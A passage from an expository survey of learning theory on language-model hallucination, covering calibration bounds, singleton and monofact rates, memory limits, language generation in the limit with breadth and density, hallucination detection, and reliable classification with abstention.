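where |E| is now the smallest number of wrong answers to any question. For birthdays, 2/|E| is about half a percentage point. The next term makes the bound worthless for small data sets, since it subtracts 90 points when N is 10,000, but only 1.5 points when N is 100 million.

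A model that may abstain without penalty still has a minimum error rate because of δ. If the training text gives a date in 70 percent of its replies and abstains in the other 30 percent, whoever the question is about, a model that matches the text will do the same. It will therefore guess a date for 70 percent of the questions whose answers it never saw.

Kalai and colleagues describe such a model in their proof. When the training text contains the answer to a question, the model gives the right date 70 percent of the time and abstains 30 percent of the time. When it doesn't, the model also abstains 30 percent of the time and otherwise picks a date at random. Suppose 30 percent of users' questions are unfamiliar in this sense, which corresponds to a singleton rate of about 21 percent. The table compares this model with three others that have the same training data.

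| Model | Right date | Wrong date | Abstains | δ | Errors if abstention counts as one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matches the training replies | 49% | 21% | 30% | 0 | 51% |
| Matches them on familiar questions, abstains on the rest | 49% | 0% | 51% | 0.21 | 51% |
| Answers every familiar question, abstains on the rest | 70% | 0% | 30% | 0.42 | 30% |
| Always abstains | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0.70 | 100% |

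A model that always abstains never errs. It gives abstentions a probability of 1, while the training text gives them 0.3, so δ is 0.7. The singleton rate can't be much above 70 percent, because only 70 percent of the training replies give an answer. The bound is therefore zero or less, which is consistent with the model making no errors.

The third model is more useful and abstains exactly as often as the training text does, but its δ is 0.42 because it abstains on different questions. The people who wrote the training text abstained when they didn't know a date, or for no reason at all. A model that copies them abstains where they did, rather than where it lacks the information to answer. The second model eliminates all the errors with the smallest δ of the three, which equals the singleton rate, as the bound requires.

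The last column shows what happens if the grader forces an answer. The first two models then score the same, although one of them states falsehoods and the other never does. No model can do much better than 30 percent, whether or not it matches its training text, because a guess at an unfamiliar birthday is right only once in 365 attempts. Kalai and colleagues have a separate theorem for questions with exactly one valid reply and no abstention, and it contains no δ:

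err ≥ 2(1 − 1/C)·opt

C is the smallest number of possible replies to any question, and opt is the lowest error rate that any model of a given design can reach on the is-it-valid test with the best threshold. The bound applies to trigram models, an old design that predicts each word from the two before it. Suppose such a model must complete "She lost it and was completely out of" with "her mind" or "his mind", and then do the same for the sentence beginning with "He". Its prediction depends only on the words "out of" in both cases, so it errs on at least half of these questions. A model can avoid the bound through δ only if it can decline to answer.

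### More abstentions, or a different kind of training

Kalai and colleagues say that their analysis contradicts the intuition that a model would stop guessing if its training text contained more examples of "I don't know". Suppose that developers add one abstention for every example already in the data, on the same questions. The number of singletons stays the same while N doubles, so the singleton rate falls from 21 to 10.5 percent. A model that matches the new text gives the right date for 24.5 percent of questions, gives a wrong date for 10.5 percent, and abstains on 65 percent. The error rate per question has halved because the model answers half as often, but the error rate per answer is still 30 percent.

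Where the abstentions occur matters more than how many there are. If the training text contained no answers to questions about obscure people, it would have few singletons and the lower bound would be very small. But the model would then learn nothing about them, including birthdays it could have remembered.

During pretraining, developers adjust the model to reduce its average value of −log p̂(x), where p̂(x) is the probability that the model gives to a text x from the training source. If the model gives the texts above the threshold a total probability of 60 percent when the source gives them 80 percent, raising all of those probabilities by a small common factor, and lowering the others to compensate, would reduce the average. Kalai and colleagues calculate that the rate of this improvement is exactly δ, so a model that no such adjustment can improve has a δ of zero. Post-training can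 completely break this link between the model and the text.

Nothing keeps δ near zero once developers train the model for another purpose, such as avoiding false statements. Kalai and colleagues expect a finished model that doesn't hallucinate to be poorly calibrated in their sense. Kalai and Vempala cite OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 became less well calibrated after post-training. That finding is only suggestive, because OpenAI measured the model's confidence in its answers to a multiple-choice exam, and a model can have calibrated confidence while writing nothing like its training text.

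The theorem applies to only one stage of training, so Kalai and colleagues can consistently deny that hallucinations are inevitable. They add that it can be easier for a small model to identify the questions it can't answer. A model with no Māori can decline every question in Māori, while one trained on a little of the language has to estimate how likely its answers are to be correct. They attribute the errors that remain after post-training largely to benchmarks that reward guessing, but this claim doesn't follow from the bound.

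### An experiment with controlled repetition

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the link between rare facts and hallucination by controlling how often each fact appeared in the training data. They began with bigram models, which predict each item from the one before it. Each fact came from the film database IMDb and listed an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year. Each model trained on 10,000 of these statements and then produced 10,000 of its own. As the monofact rate rose from 0 to 100 percent, the hallucination rate rose almost linearly from about 0 to about 50 percent.

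The direction of the effect agrees with Kalai and Vempala's bound. The slope is half what perfect calibration would require, but calibration worsened as the monofact rate rose, and the bound allows for that. Miao and Kearns use the inequality as a guide and don't check it number by number, since the size of the effect varied a good deal with the model and the data.

They then deliberately worsened the model's calibration by counting some training statements twice. In some cases, repeating 312 of the 5,000 training statements, about 6 percent, halved the hallucination rate. The monofact rate had not changed, so the improvement came from the model matching its training text less closely.

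For a more realistic test, they fine-tuned four language models on invented biographies, with monofact rates from 15.5 to 99.8 percent. They trained T5-Small, a small model from Google, at a monofact rate of about 28 percent and repeated 5 percent of the examples ten times each during the last third of training. Hallucinations fell by roughly 40 percent. The model's accuracy on direct prompts, such as the start of a sentence giving someone's birthday, stayed about level, but it kept improving in a model they trained without the repetition.

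The effect of timing depended on the model's design. Late repetition helped the two T5 models but increased hallucination in two versions of GPT-2, whose general design is closer to that of today's chatbots. Early repetition reduced hallucination in the GPT-2 models by 8 to 10 percent. The 40 percent figure is therefore weak evidence of what the method would do for a current chatbot. The data also contained no abstentions, so the experiments bear on Kalai and Vempala's original bound but don't test the later version. The models could make fewer errors only by more often stating facts they had learned, and Miao and Kearns warn that a model trained like this may bring up the repeated facts too readily.

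### Limited memory

The third model in the table answers every familiar question and abstains on all the others. It must therefore store which questions its training text answered, but its memory is finite. Guo and Li (2026), in *Hallucination is a Consequence of Space-Optimality*, ask what kinds of error a model should make if it lacks the memory to avoid them all.

They first remove the cause of error behind the earlier bounds, which is that some facts are missing from the training data. In their setting, the model has seen every fact, and any other plausible claim counts as false. The facts are selected at random from a vast pool of claims, and no pattern helps to identify them. The model reads a claim and returns a score between 0 and 1, its confidence that the claim is a fact. A low score amounts to declining to assert the claim, which is correct if the claim is false and an omission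 if it is true.

The problem assigns one penalty to low scores on facts and another to high scores on false claims. Guo and Li prove that the memory needed per fact, in bits, is the smallest possible Kullback–Leibler divergence between the scores of facts and the scores of false claims, given the limits on both kinds of error. This divergence is a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. The result is exact in the limit as the share of facts in the pool approaches zero.

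Imagine a program that calculates a ten-bit checksum for each claim and compares it with ten bits that it looks up in memory. Its designer has filled the memory so that every fact matches. A false claim matches by chance one time in 1,024, and the program then cannot distinguish it from a fact. Suppose the facts are 10,000 valid identity numbers and the pool of claims is all 10 trillion 13-digit numbers. With ten bits of memory per fact, the program accepts all the valid numbers and about 10 billion invalid ones.

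Guo and Li show how a model can best use its memory under logarithmic loss, the usual measure in training. For a score of x, the loss is −ln x if the claim is a fact and −ln(1 − x) if it is false. At the optimum, all facts and a fraction q of the false claims get the same score, and the remaining false claims get zero. With B bits of memory per fact, q is 1/2^B, however the two kinds of error are weighted. No confidence threshold can remove the false claims that share the facts' score without also removing all the facts.

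This conclusion depends heavily on how omissions are penalized. Under logarithmic loss, giving even one fact a score of zero makes the loss infinite, so the model can't forget some facts to store others better. Guo and Li also treat the case in which the model either accepts or rejects each claim and may reject a set share of the facts. By their formula, a model with ten bits per fact that may omit half of the facts can reduce the share of false claims it accepts from 1 in 1,024 to about 1 in 4 million.

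They also say that a model can avoid accepting any false claim only if it rejects everything or has unlimited memory. This is true as the pool of plausible claims grows without end, but not for a pool of fixed size. A model with ten bits of memory for each of 10,000 valid identity numbers has 100,000 bits, enough to store an exact list of about 3,000 of them at some 33 bits each. If it rejects every number not on the list, it never accepts an invalid number and recognises 30 percent of the valid ones. If omissions do little harm, this is the better model, and the theorem then limits how many valid numbers a model can recognise.

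Whether the shared score is high also depends on how training weights facts and false claims. If training gives the average fact and the average false claim equal weight, the best shared score with ten bits is 99.9 percent. That confidence is justified when half of the claims that people ask about are true. If training instead gives equal weight to every number in the pool, the best shared score is about one in a million, because the invalid numbers that pass outnumber the valid ones by roughly a million to one. The model still can't tell the valid numbers from the invalid ones that pass, but its errors are no longer confident.

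Guo and Li checked the predictions on small networks trained to recognise 15,145 random strings of letters. Some false strings scored as high as the true ones, and giving more weight to facts increased the number of false strings accepted. They also fine-tuned Qwen3.5-2B, an openly available language model, on 10,000 facts at a time, either random identity numbers or real ISBNs (book identification numbers). In all twelve runs, the divergence between the scores for facts and the scores for false claims was 14 to 22 percent above the theoretical minimum for the model's errors. These runs gave facts between half and four times the weight of false claims, so they tested the theory where it predicts high confidence.

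Limited memory may explain the invented references, which the singleton rate could not. Guo and Li argue that grammar, reasoning and other structured knowledge usually take priority over facts such as titles when a model's memory is limited. A title may therefore appear many times in the training text and still get too few bits. A model that can look facts up in an outside source doesn't face this limit. Kalai and Vempala likewise saw a case for letting a model consult a database of facts as it writes, even if the database contains nothing beyond the training text.

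## Proofs that ask for variety as well as truth

The bounds on pretrained models depend on how often a model produces each kind of text. Another line of theory concerns only which texts a model can produce. A model might fail by producing invalid texts or by leaving out valid ones, and the impossibility results depend on whether leaving out valid texts counts as a failure.

### Generating without identifying the language

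Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2024), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, describe a game between an adversary and a generator. A language here is any infinite set of strings, such as the grammatical sentences of English or the true statements on some subject. Both players know a list of candidate languages, which may be infinite. The adversary secretly picks one, K, and reveals its strings one at a time, in any order, as long as every string in K eventually appears. After each string, the generator outputs one that the adversary has not yet revealed. Nobody tells the generator whether its output was valid. It wins if, from some step onwards, all its outputs belong to K.

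The acceptable set at each step is therefore K without the revealed strings, which rules out a generator that only repeats its examples.

Suppose K contains numbers instead of strings, and is either all whole numbers, including the negative ones, or all whole numbers from some lowest number upwards. If the adversary reveals 5, 3 and 9, the generator can output 10, which belongs to every candidate that contains 9. A generator that always adds one to the largest number it has seen never makes an error.

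The learner never finds out what K is, though, and no learner can be sure of doing so. E. Mark Gold studied this harder task, called identification, in 1967. The learner guesses a language after each example, and it succeeds if, from some point on, every guess is right. The adversary can start with 0, 1, 2 and so on until the learner guesses "0 and upwards", which it must do at some point because that may be the truth. The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the learner guesses "−1 and upwards", then reveals −2, and so on. Continuing forever, the adversary reveals every whole number, so K contains them all and the learner has guessed wrongly infinitely many times. In 1980 Dana Angluin worked out exactly which collections of languages allow identification, and few interesting ones do.

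Kleinberg and Mullainathan prove that generation, by contrast, is possible for every countable collection, meaning any collection whose languages can be put in a list. Generating from the first language on the list that contains all the examples so far can fail. If that language contains all of K plus strings outside K, no example from K will ever rule it out.

Their generator looks for smaller languages. At step t it takes the first t languages on the list and discards any that lack a revealed string. A remaining language is critical if every remaining language before it on the list contains it, so each critical language is contained in the one before. The examples eventually eliminate every language ahead of K that does not contain K, and from then on K is critical. Once t is also large enough that the first t languages include K, the last critical language is K or a subset of K, so any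 new string from it is valid.

So if only invalid outputs count as errors, a generator can avoid them after a finite time, although it cannot detect when it has reached that point. This result depends on K being on the list. In *Agnostic Language Identification and Generation*, Høgsgaard and Pabbaraju (2026) let the examples come from any source. They prove that for every generator, some source makes it fail with probability arbitrarily close to 1 at infinitely many sample sizes.

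### When omissions count as failures

Kleinberg and Mullainathan's generator may achieve validity by restricting its output to ever smaller parts of K. They asked whether a generator could avoid this and keep its breadth, meaning how much of the range of valid outputs it produces. Kalavasis, Mehrotra and Velegkas (2024), in *On the Limits of Language Generation*, observe that a model whose only output is "I am a language model" never hallucinates. They therefore also count leaving out valid strings as a failure. After enough examples, the strings the generator can output must be exactly the strings of K that it has not yet seen.

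The whole-number example shows why the task becomes impossible again. The adversary reveals 0, 1, 2 and so on until the generator's range is exactly the unseen numbers above 0. This must happen eventually, because K could be "0 and upwards". The adversary then reveals −1 and continues upwards until the range is exactly the unseen numbers above −1, then reveals −2, and so on. K is therefore all the whole numbers, but at infinitely many points the generator could not produce any number below the lowest one it had seen.

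*Exploring Facets of Language Generation in the Limit* (Charikar and Pabbaraju, 2024) proves an impossibility for a weaker requirement called exhaustive generation. If the examples stop, the generator is still allowed finitely many errors, and strings it has already seen or produced count towards its coverage. The generator in the example still fails, because finitely many errors can't cover the infinitely many numbers below the lowest one seen.

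Kalavasis and colleagues show that the problem is general by turning a generator with full breadth into a learner that identifies K. After t examples, the learner goes through the candidates in order and picks the first one that agrees with the generator on the first t possible strings. A candidate agrees if, among those strings, it contains exactly the ones the generator has been given or can output. Once the generator's range matches K, every wrong candidate ahead of K differs from K on some string, and the check finds that string when t is large enough, so the learner settles on K. A collection that does not allow identification therefore can't allow full breadth either.

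True examples never show that a candidate is too large. A generator with full breadth would provide that evidence, because any string it cannot produce must lie outside K.

The proof requires a program that can determine whether the generator could output a given string. Kalavasis and colleagues show that such a program exists for any model that writes one piece of text at a time, as chatbots do. Charikar and Pabbaraju's impossibility proof doesn't require such a program. They also found a collection of languages that allows exhaustive generation but not identification, so their looser form of breadth is slightly easier to achieve than identification.

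Tolerating a finite number of omissions does not help much. Kalavasis and colleagues prove that generators of the same kind whose range eventually stops changing still cannot meet this weaker requirement without identification.

### Covering half of the language

A milder demand is to cover a fixed share of K. Jon Kleinberg and Fan Wei defined this share in *Density Measures for Language Generation* (2025). They put all possible strings in a fixed order, which *Dense Language Generation Made Simple* (2026) interprets as deciding which strings count as early or important. If O is the set of all strings that the generator ever outputs, then

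lower density = lim inf (n → ∞) of |O ∩ {first n strings of K}| / n

A lower density of 1/2 means that, for large n, the generator outputs at least about half of the first n strings of K.

A generator that adds one to the largest number seen can have density zero. An adversary can reveal 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, with a small number after each to fill the gaps. If the generator may repeat itself, its only outputs are 11, 101, 1,001 and so on. Kleinberg and Mullainathan's general method can have density zero too.

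*Language Generation and Identification From Partial Enumeration* (Kleinberg and Wei, 2025) shows that a generator can stop making errors and still guarantee a density of 1/2 for every countable collection. No generator can guarantee more, even if it is given K, because the adversary can claim about half of the strings first. This limit assumes that the generator produces one string for each example. If it produces C strings for each example, the benchmark is C/(C+1), or 90 percent when C is nine, as Kleinberg and Wei note in *Characterizing Local Breadth in Language Generation* (2026).

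A generator can guess beyond the range of the examples it has seen and still make only finitely many errors. In the whole-number example, it could output the number just below each new lowest number it sees. If K has a lowest number, new lows occur only finitely often, so the errors stop. If K has no lowest number and the adversary reveals −1, −3, −5 and so on, the generator outputs −2, −4, −6 and so on.

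Density covers everything the generator outputs in an endless run while new examples keep arriving. Full breadth concerns what it could output if the examples stopped. A developer who finishes training a model and then releases it is closer to the second situation, so the density theorem guarantees that developer less than the figure of one half suggests.

A generator can also produce a good overall share of a language while completely neglecting one topic. Kleinberg and Wei (2026) therefore measure local density, the share produced within every sufficiently large region of the language. For any value from 0 to 1/2, including 0, some collection contains a language for which that value is the best local density a generator can guarantee. If strings vary along several dimensions, as in the numerical representations that language models use, a generator that does best for one possible K may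 have to do worse for another.

### Errors that never stop but become rare

Other papers from 2026 relax the demand for truth by allowing a generator to make errors forever, as long as the errors are a limited share of its outputs.

Panigrahi and colleagues study collections of languages too large to fit on a list, because a generator can stop making errors on any collection that does fit. For every rate β above 0 and up to 1, they construct a collection for which a generator can keep its error rate down to β but no lower. There is also a collection for which the adversary can prevent any given generator from ever producing a valid string. These collections are far from what arises in practice. All possible programs fit on a list, so a collection that does not fit must include languages that no program can recognise.

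Permitting more errors does not always make more breadth possible. Panigrahi and colleagues construct a collection for which a generator can stop making errors but has density zero, and no permitted error rate allows a higher density.

Allowing rare errors helps a great deal in another setting, where the adversary never reveals part of K. Strauss, Butoi and Cotterell (2026), in *Generating in the Limit with Infinitely Many Hallucinations*, measure a generator's precision, the share of its outputs that are valid, and its recall, which is essentially density. Suppose the adversary reveals only a tenth of K. The best known guarantee for a generator that must eventually stop making errors is a recall of 5 percent. Strauss and colleagues guarantee 90 percent if errors may continue while their share of the outputs falls to zero.

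A simple rule shows how this is possible. At steps 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, the generator outputs the next unused string from a list of all possible strings, whether valid or not. At every other step, it outputs a string chosen to be valid. The guesses are sparse enough that precision still tends to 100 percent, and they eventually include every string of K that the adversary withheld. Recall sets no time limit, so an important string could take billions of steps to appear.

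In *A Theory of Time-Sensitive Language Generation*, Ganju, McVoy and colleagues (2026) count the nth string of K only if the generator outputs it by a deadline, step D(n). They prove that for some collections, a generator that eventually stops making errors can't guarantee a density above zero, however generous the deadlines. If its error rate only has to fall towards zero, it can guarantee a density of 1/2 for any deadlines that grow faster than linearly in n. With linear deadlines, such as D(n) = 10n, it again can't guarantee any positive density for some collections.

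The adversary in the proof uses a series of ever larger languages, each a negligible part of K. It reveals strings from one of these languages for so long that a careful generator must act as if that language were K. Meanwhile, deadlines pass for strings outside that language, and the generator can meet them only by outputting strings that would be errors if that language were K.

Ganju and colleagues also calculate how many errors this takes. If D(n) = n², a generator whose total number of errors after t steps grows more slowly than √t ends up with density zero in the worst case, while one whose errors grow slightly faster than √t can reach density 1/2. At step one million, only the first 1,000 strings are due, and √t is also 1,000, or 0.1 percent of the outputs. The theorem ignores constant factors, so 1,000 is a rough scale, not a predicted number of errors.

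### Choosing a model from true examples

In all these games, the learner can build any generator, but a developer usually chooses among the models that a particular design can produce. Wu, Grama and Szpankowski (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, prove that a learner restricted in this way may be unable to avoid hallucination even if it has only two models to choose from, one of which never errs, and every training example is true.

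Their proof uses points on a line, but a version with sentences conveys the idea. Suppose a learner must choose between two models, one that writes only about rivers and one that writes only about mountains. In one world, everything the river model writes is true, but only a small, scattered fraction of what the mountain model could write is true. In the other world, the roles are reversed. In both worlds, all the training sentences are true, and half are about rivers and half about mountains. If there are enough scattered truths that the sample probably repeats none of them, the learner can't tell the worlds apart. For any sample size, there is a case in which the learner has a probability of more than 1/3 of picking the wrong model, and almost everything that model writes is false.

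Restricting the choice to two models forces an answer, because neither model can abstain. A learner free to choose any model could pick one that only repeats the training examples, so Wu and colleagues require the chosen model to carry as much information as the source of the examples.

An unrestricted learner can meet this requirement if the set of truths belongs to a known family with a finite VC dimension. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group of statements that the family's members can divide into true and false in every possible way. When it is finite, enough examples constrain what else can be true. But a learner restricted to two models may have to hallucinate even when there are only two possible sets of truths.

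### Detecting errors and abstaining exactly when wrong

Another proposal leaves the generator unchanged and adds a detector that replaces its false outputs with "I don't know". Karbasi, Sous and colleagues (2025), in *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models*, study a related task. A detector receives the strings of K one by one and can check whether a model can output any given string. It must eventually judge correctly whether the model can output anything outside K.

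They prove that detection is possible for exactly those collections that allow identification. If a learner can identify K, the detector can compare the model's range with K on more and more strings. Conversely, a learner can run the detector on each candidate language as if it were a model's range. The examples eliminate candidates that lack part of K, and the detector eliminates those that contain strings outside K. The learner picks the first candidate that passes both tests.

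Karbasi and colleagues illustrate the impossibility with the multiples of 1, the multiples of 2, the multiples of 3 and so on. This example is mistaken, because detection is possible for this collection. If K is the multiples of 6, for example, the adversary must eventually reveal 6, and from then on the smallest number revealed identifies K. The impossibility does hold for the earlier collection of sets of whole numbers with or without a lowest member.

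Their theorem is about judging a model's whole range of outputs, while a filter judges one output at a time. But a filter that judged every string correctly would be subject to the same limit. If a program produced random strings and the filter let through exactly the valid ones, the two together would be a generator with full breadth and no errors. Kalavasis and colleagues' theorem rules out such a generator for any collection that does not allow identification.

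Kleinberg and Mullainathan's method provides a more cautious filter, which accepts a string only if it belongs to the last critical language. After a finite time, the filter never accepts an invalid string, though it may reject many valid ones. True examples are therefore enough for a model to learn to abstain whenever it would be wrong, but in general they are not enough for it to also learn to answer whenever it would be right.

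Labelled errors remove the obstacle. Suppose the detector eventually receives every possible string, each with a label saying whether it belongs to K. It can report that the model makes no errors until it receives an invalid string that the model can output. Karbasi and colleagues prove that this works for every countable collection, and Kalavasis and colleagues prove that such labels also make full breadth possible. Both groups take these results as support for training models on human feedback. The support is only qualitative, because people could not label every false statement, and a later string could always overturn a report of no errors. Experiments are needed to find out how well real models detect their own errors.

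### How narrow output differs from abstention

A generator that keeps to a narrow part of K avoids errors much as a chatbot does by often abstaining. It can output "I am a language model" where the chatbot would say "I don't know". Both give up some true outputs because they can't distinguish them from false ones.

But the generator isn't asked any questions, so it can stay on safe subjects forever and still produce something new and true at every step. A chatbot that doesn't know one woman's birthday can't satisfy the person who asked by giving someone else's. When a chatbot abstains, the user also knows that an answer is missing, whereas a reader of a narrow generator's output can't tell what it leaves out. Coverage therefore has no counterpart in the basic game, and a density of 1/2 does not mean that a generator can answer half of the questions people might ask.

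Kleinberg and Mullainathan also consider a version with prompts, which is closer to asking a model questions. At each step the adversary supplies the beginning of a string, and the generator must complete it into a string of K that the adversary has not revealed. If every candidate language contains arbitrarily long completions of every prompt, the generator can still stop making errors after a finite time, even on prompts unlike any of its examples.

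Without prompts, if the list of candidate languages is finite, a fixed number of examples is enough to prevent all later errors. With prompts, this stronger guarantee can fail even when there are only two candidates. For example, suppose both languages contain every string of a's and b's that begins with a. Of the strings that begin with b, one language contains those of odd length and the other those of even length. An adversary can reveal any number of strings that begin with a and then give the prompt b. The generator must then guess whether the full string should have odd or even length, and it may guess wrong.

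Adding abstentions to both languages changes this result. Suppose each language also contains infinitely many variants of "I don't know" as completions of b. The generator can then use a new variant each time and never make an error, however few examples it has seen. If full breadth were required, a generator that could complete b only with these variants would fail.

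## Learning theory in which the learner may say "I don't know"

A learner given questions with their right answers can often work out which new questions it can answer. Learning theorists have studied such learners since the 1980s, mostly on questions with two possible answers. They call each possible rule linking questions to answers a hypothesis, and the set of rules under consideration the hypothesis class.

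Leslie Valiant's 1984 definition of learning, known as PAC ("probably approximately correct") learning, lets the learner answer every question and get a small share wrong. Several later definitions forbid wrong answers and count abstentions instead.

### Three ways to forbid wrong answers

Rivest and Sloan (1988), in *Learning Complicated Concepts Reliably and Usefully*, define a learner as reliable if it says "Yes" only when the right answer is yes and "No" only when it is no. It may also say "I don't know". As they point out, a learner that looks at no examples and always abstains is reliable, so they also require the learner to be useful. Given enough examples, it must, with probability at least 1 − δ, abstain on less than a fraction ε of new questions from the same source. An unlucky set of examples can therefore make the learner abstain more often but can't make it give a false answer.

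Rivest and Sloan's example is the tax rule for who counts as someone's dependant. A learner may fail to classify an underage great-great-great-granddaughter whose parents, grandparents and so on have all died, but it should say that it doesn't know. Reliability also helps their learner acquire a complicated concept in steps, where its answers at one step become material for the next. By abstaining when unsure, it can skip doubtful examples and keep early mistakes out of later steps.

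In *Knows What It Knows*, Li, Littman and Walsh (2008) let an adversary pick the questions one at a time, rather than assuming they come from a fixed source. The learner sees the right answer whenever it abstains. One wrong answer makes the whole run a failure, although the definition permits a small chance of failure and a small inaccuracy in numerical answers. The number of abstentions must stay below a limit fixed in advance, however long the run.

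They had in mind programs that learn by acting, such as one that looks for the cheapest route through a network. A program that guesses the cost of an untried road may settle on a worse route forever. If it can tell that it doesn't know the cost, it can try the road and find out.

El-Yaniv and Wiener (2010), in *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification*, return to random questions. They define perfect learning as having an error rate of zero with certainty, and ask how much coverage a learner can then guarantee. Their definition is so close to the one from 1988 that *Noise-tolerant, Reliable Active Classification with Comparison Queries* (2020) treats the two as one framework under different names.

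In all three definitions, the acceptable set consists of the right answer and "I don't know", and the limit on abstentions rules out a learner that always abstains.

### The agreement rule

The same rule works for all three definitions. The learner keeps every hypothesis in the class that fits all its examples. If those hypotheses all give the same answer to a new question, the learner gives that answer. Otherwise it abstains.

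The proof that this rule never errs assumes that the true hypothesis h\* is in the class and that every answer in the training data is right. Then h\* fits all the examples, so the learner keeps it. If all the hypotheses the learner keeps give the same answer to a question, h\* gives that answer too, so the answer is right. The proof holds for any number of examples and any source of questions.

No other learner can answer more questions and still be sure of never erring. If it gave an answer contradicted by some hypothesis that fits its examples, it would be wrong whenever that hypothesis was true. The hypothesis class and the examples therefore limit how many questions any method can answer without risking error. *Reliable learning in challenging environments* (2023) proves that the region of agreement is still the limit when an attacker may tamper with the data.

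A learner can often apply the rule without listing the hypotheses. El-Yaniv and Wiener show this for linear classifiers, which divide points into two kinds with a straight line or its equivalent in more dimensions. The learner adds the new point to its examples, first as one kind and then as the other, and abstains if a line can separate the two kinds in both cases. Most practical systems instead abstain when a confidence score falls below a threshold.

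### How much the rule can cover

Suppose a courier charges extra for parcels above a fixed weight limit, somewhere between 0 and 10 kg, and a learner has to predict from past parcels whether a new one will be charged extra. The heaviest past parcel at the normal price weighed 4.1 kg, and the lightest with the extra charge weighed 4.3 kg. The limit must lie between these two weights, so the learner says "I don't know" only for parcels in that range.

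If the weights of n past parcels are spread evenly at random, the nearest one on each side of the true limit is, on average, about 1/n of the range away, so the region of doubt covers about 2/n of the range. After 1,000 parcels, the learner abstains on about 0.2 percent of new ones and classifies the rest correctly. A learner that must always answer could place the limit midway between the two nearest examples and would be wrong about 0.05 percent of the time. In this case, the learner that can abstain does so about four times for each error it prevents.

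A small change to the problem can remove all useful coverage. Suppose the courier charges extra only within a band of weights, with both limits unknown, and no past parcel fell inside the band. Any unseen weight could lie in a band so narrow that it contains no past parcel, so the learner must abstain on all unseen weights. *The Power of Comparisons for Actively Learning Linear Classifiers* (2019) lists rectangles, the version of this problem in two or more dimensions, among the simple classes that no learner can learn both reliably and usefully.

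Coverage can be zero even when the learner has plenty of examples of both kinds. El-Yaniv and Wiener represent the questions as points on two arcs that curve towards each other like the sides of an hourglass, with a dividing line somewhere between them. Each new point sticks out slightly beyond the straight line through its neighbours on the arc, so some dividing line that fits the examples puts it on the other side, and the learner abstains on every new point, however many examples it has. With enough examples, a learner that had to answer would almost always be right. This arrangement is unfavourable, and El-Yaniv and Wiener also prove that coverage approaches 100 percent if the points come from a finite number of bell-shaped clusters.

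For arbitrary facts such as birthdays, as in the diagonal proof, the hypotheses that fit the data never all agree on an unseen question, so the learner can answer only the questions it has already seen.

The learner must decline to answer a share of new questions roughly equal to the monofact rate, so it abstains about as often as Kalai and Vempala's calibrated model states falsehoods.

Coverage can grow only if the learner knows something that connects one fact with another. For instance, if it knows that two people have the same birthday, every hypothesis assigns them the same date, so an example giving one person's birthday also settles the other's.

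### Ten mistakes or 1,023 abstentions

When an adversary picks the questions, the agreement rule abstains at most |H| − 1 times for a class of |H| hypotheses. After each abstention the learner receives the right answer, which eliminates at least one hypothesis and never the true one. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a bar in which one patron starts a fight whenever he is present, unless another patron, the peacemaker, is there too. With ten patrons, there are 90 possible pairs of troublemaker and peacemaker, so the learner abstains at most 89 times before it can predict the outcome for all 1,024 possible groups of patrons.

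A learner that may make mistakes can instead give the answer that most of the remaining hypotheses give. With this method, called halving, each mistake eliminates at least half of those hypotheses, so a class of 1,024 (2^10) hypotheses allows at most ten mistakes. Under the agreement rule, the same class allows up to 1,023 abstentions.

Threshold problems can reach both bounds. Suppose the answer is "yes" for every number from 0 up to an unknown threshold, which is at most 1,023, and "no" for larger numbers. Against a learner that may not err, the adversary asks about 1,023, then 1,022, and so on. The right answer is "no" each time, which rules out only one possible threshold, so the learner abstains 1,023 times. Against halving, the adversary repeatedly asks about the middle of the remaining range and makes each of the learner's answers wrong, causing ten mistakes.

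The gap is also large for random questions. For a finite class and m examples, El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the agreement rule achieves

coverage ≥ 1 − (|H| ln 2 + ln(1/δ)) / m

With 1,024 hypotheses, 10,000 examples and a confidence of 95 percent, the formula guarantees 92.9 percent coverage without errors. The corresponding bound for a learner that answers every question replaces |H| ln 2 with ln |H| and guarantees an error rate of at most 0.1 percent. The first learner might therefore abstain on 7.1 percent of questions to avoid errors on 0.1 percent. The formula is far too pessimistic for thresholds, but El-Yaniv and Wiener show that no bound that holds for all classes can improve on it by more than a constant factor. Their example is a class in which exactly one question has the answer "yes" and the learner doesn't know which.

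Sayedi, Zadimoghaddam and Blum (2010), in *Trading off Mistakes and Don't-Know Predictions*, examine what happens between these extremes, again with an adversary. If the learner may make k mistakes, it needs at most

(k + 1) · |H|^(1/(k+1))

abstentions. Their method for one mistake and 1,024 hypotheses uses the square root of 1,024, which is 32. If fewer than 32 hypotheses disagree with the majority, the learner gives the majority answer, and otherwise it abstains. Each abstention eliminates at least 32 hypotheses, so there can be at most 32 abstentions before the mistake. The mistake leaves fewer than 32 hypotheses, and the agreement rule finishes the job with fewer than 32 further abstentions.

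| Mistakes permitted | Abstentions needed, at most |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1,023 |
| 1 | 64 |
| 2 | 30 |
| 4 | 20 |
| 10 | 0 |

Allowing one mistake saves more than 950 abstentions. The learner can reduce the 64 to about 45 by adjusting the threshold as it goes. This is also the answer to an old puzzle, which asks how many drops are enough to find the highest floor of a 1,024-storey building from which an egg survives a fall, given two eggs. A broken egg corresponds to a mistake. With the last egg, one must go up floor by floor, just as a learner with no mistakes left must use the agreement rule.

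A hypothesis class with more structure can allow a better trade-off between mistakes and abstentions. Suppose a person reacts to some unknown subset of ten ingredients, which again gives 1,024 hypotheses, and the learner must predict whether each meal will cause a reaction. One of the methods of Sayedi and colleagues abstains if the answer depends on a single untested ingredient, and then learns that ingredient's status from the outcome. If the answer depends on two or more, the method predicts a reaction, so its only mistakes are false alarms, and each one shows that all of those ingredients are safe. Each abstention settles one ingredient and each mistake at least two, so a learner that makes M mistakes abstains at most 10 − 2M times.

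### Wrong data and wrong assumptions

The guarantee of no errors fails if either assumption in its proof is false. Suppose a clerk mistakenly records an extra charge for a 2 kg parcel. The learner eliminates every limit above 2 kg, including the true one, and may then state that a 3 kg parcel costs extra. It cannot distinguish this answer from its correct ones. If it later sees a 4.1 kg parcel at the normal price, no hypothesis will fit all the examples, which shows that something is wrong.

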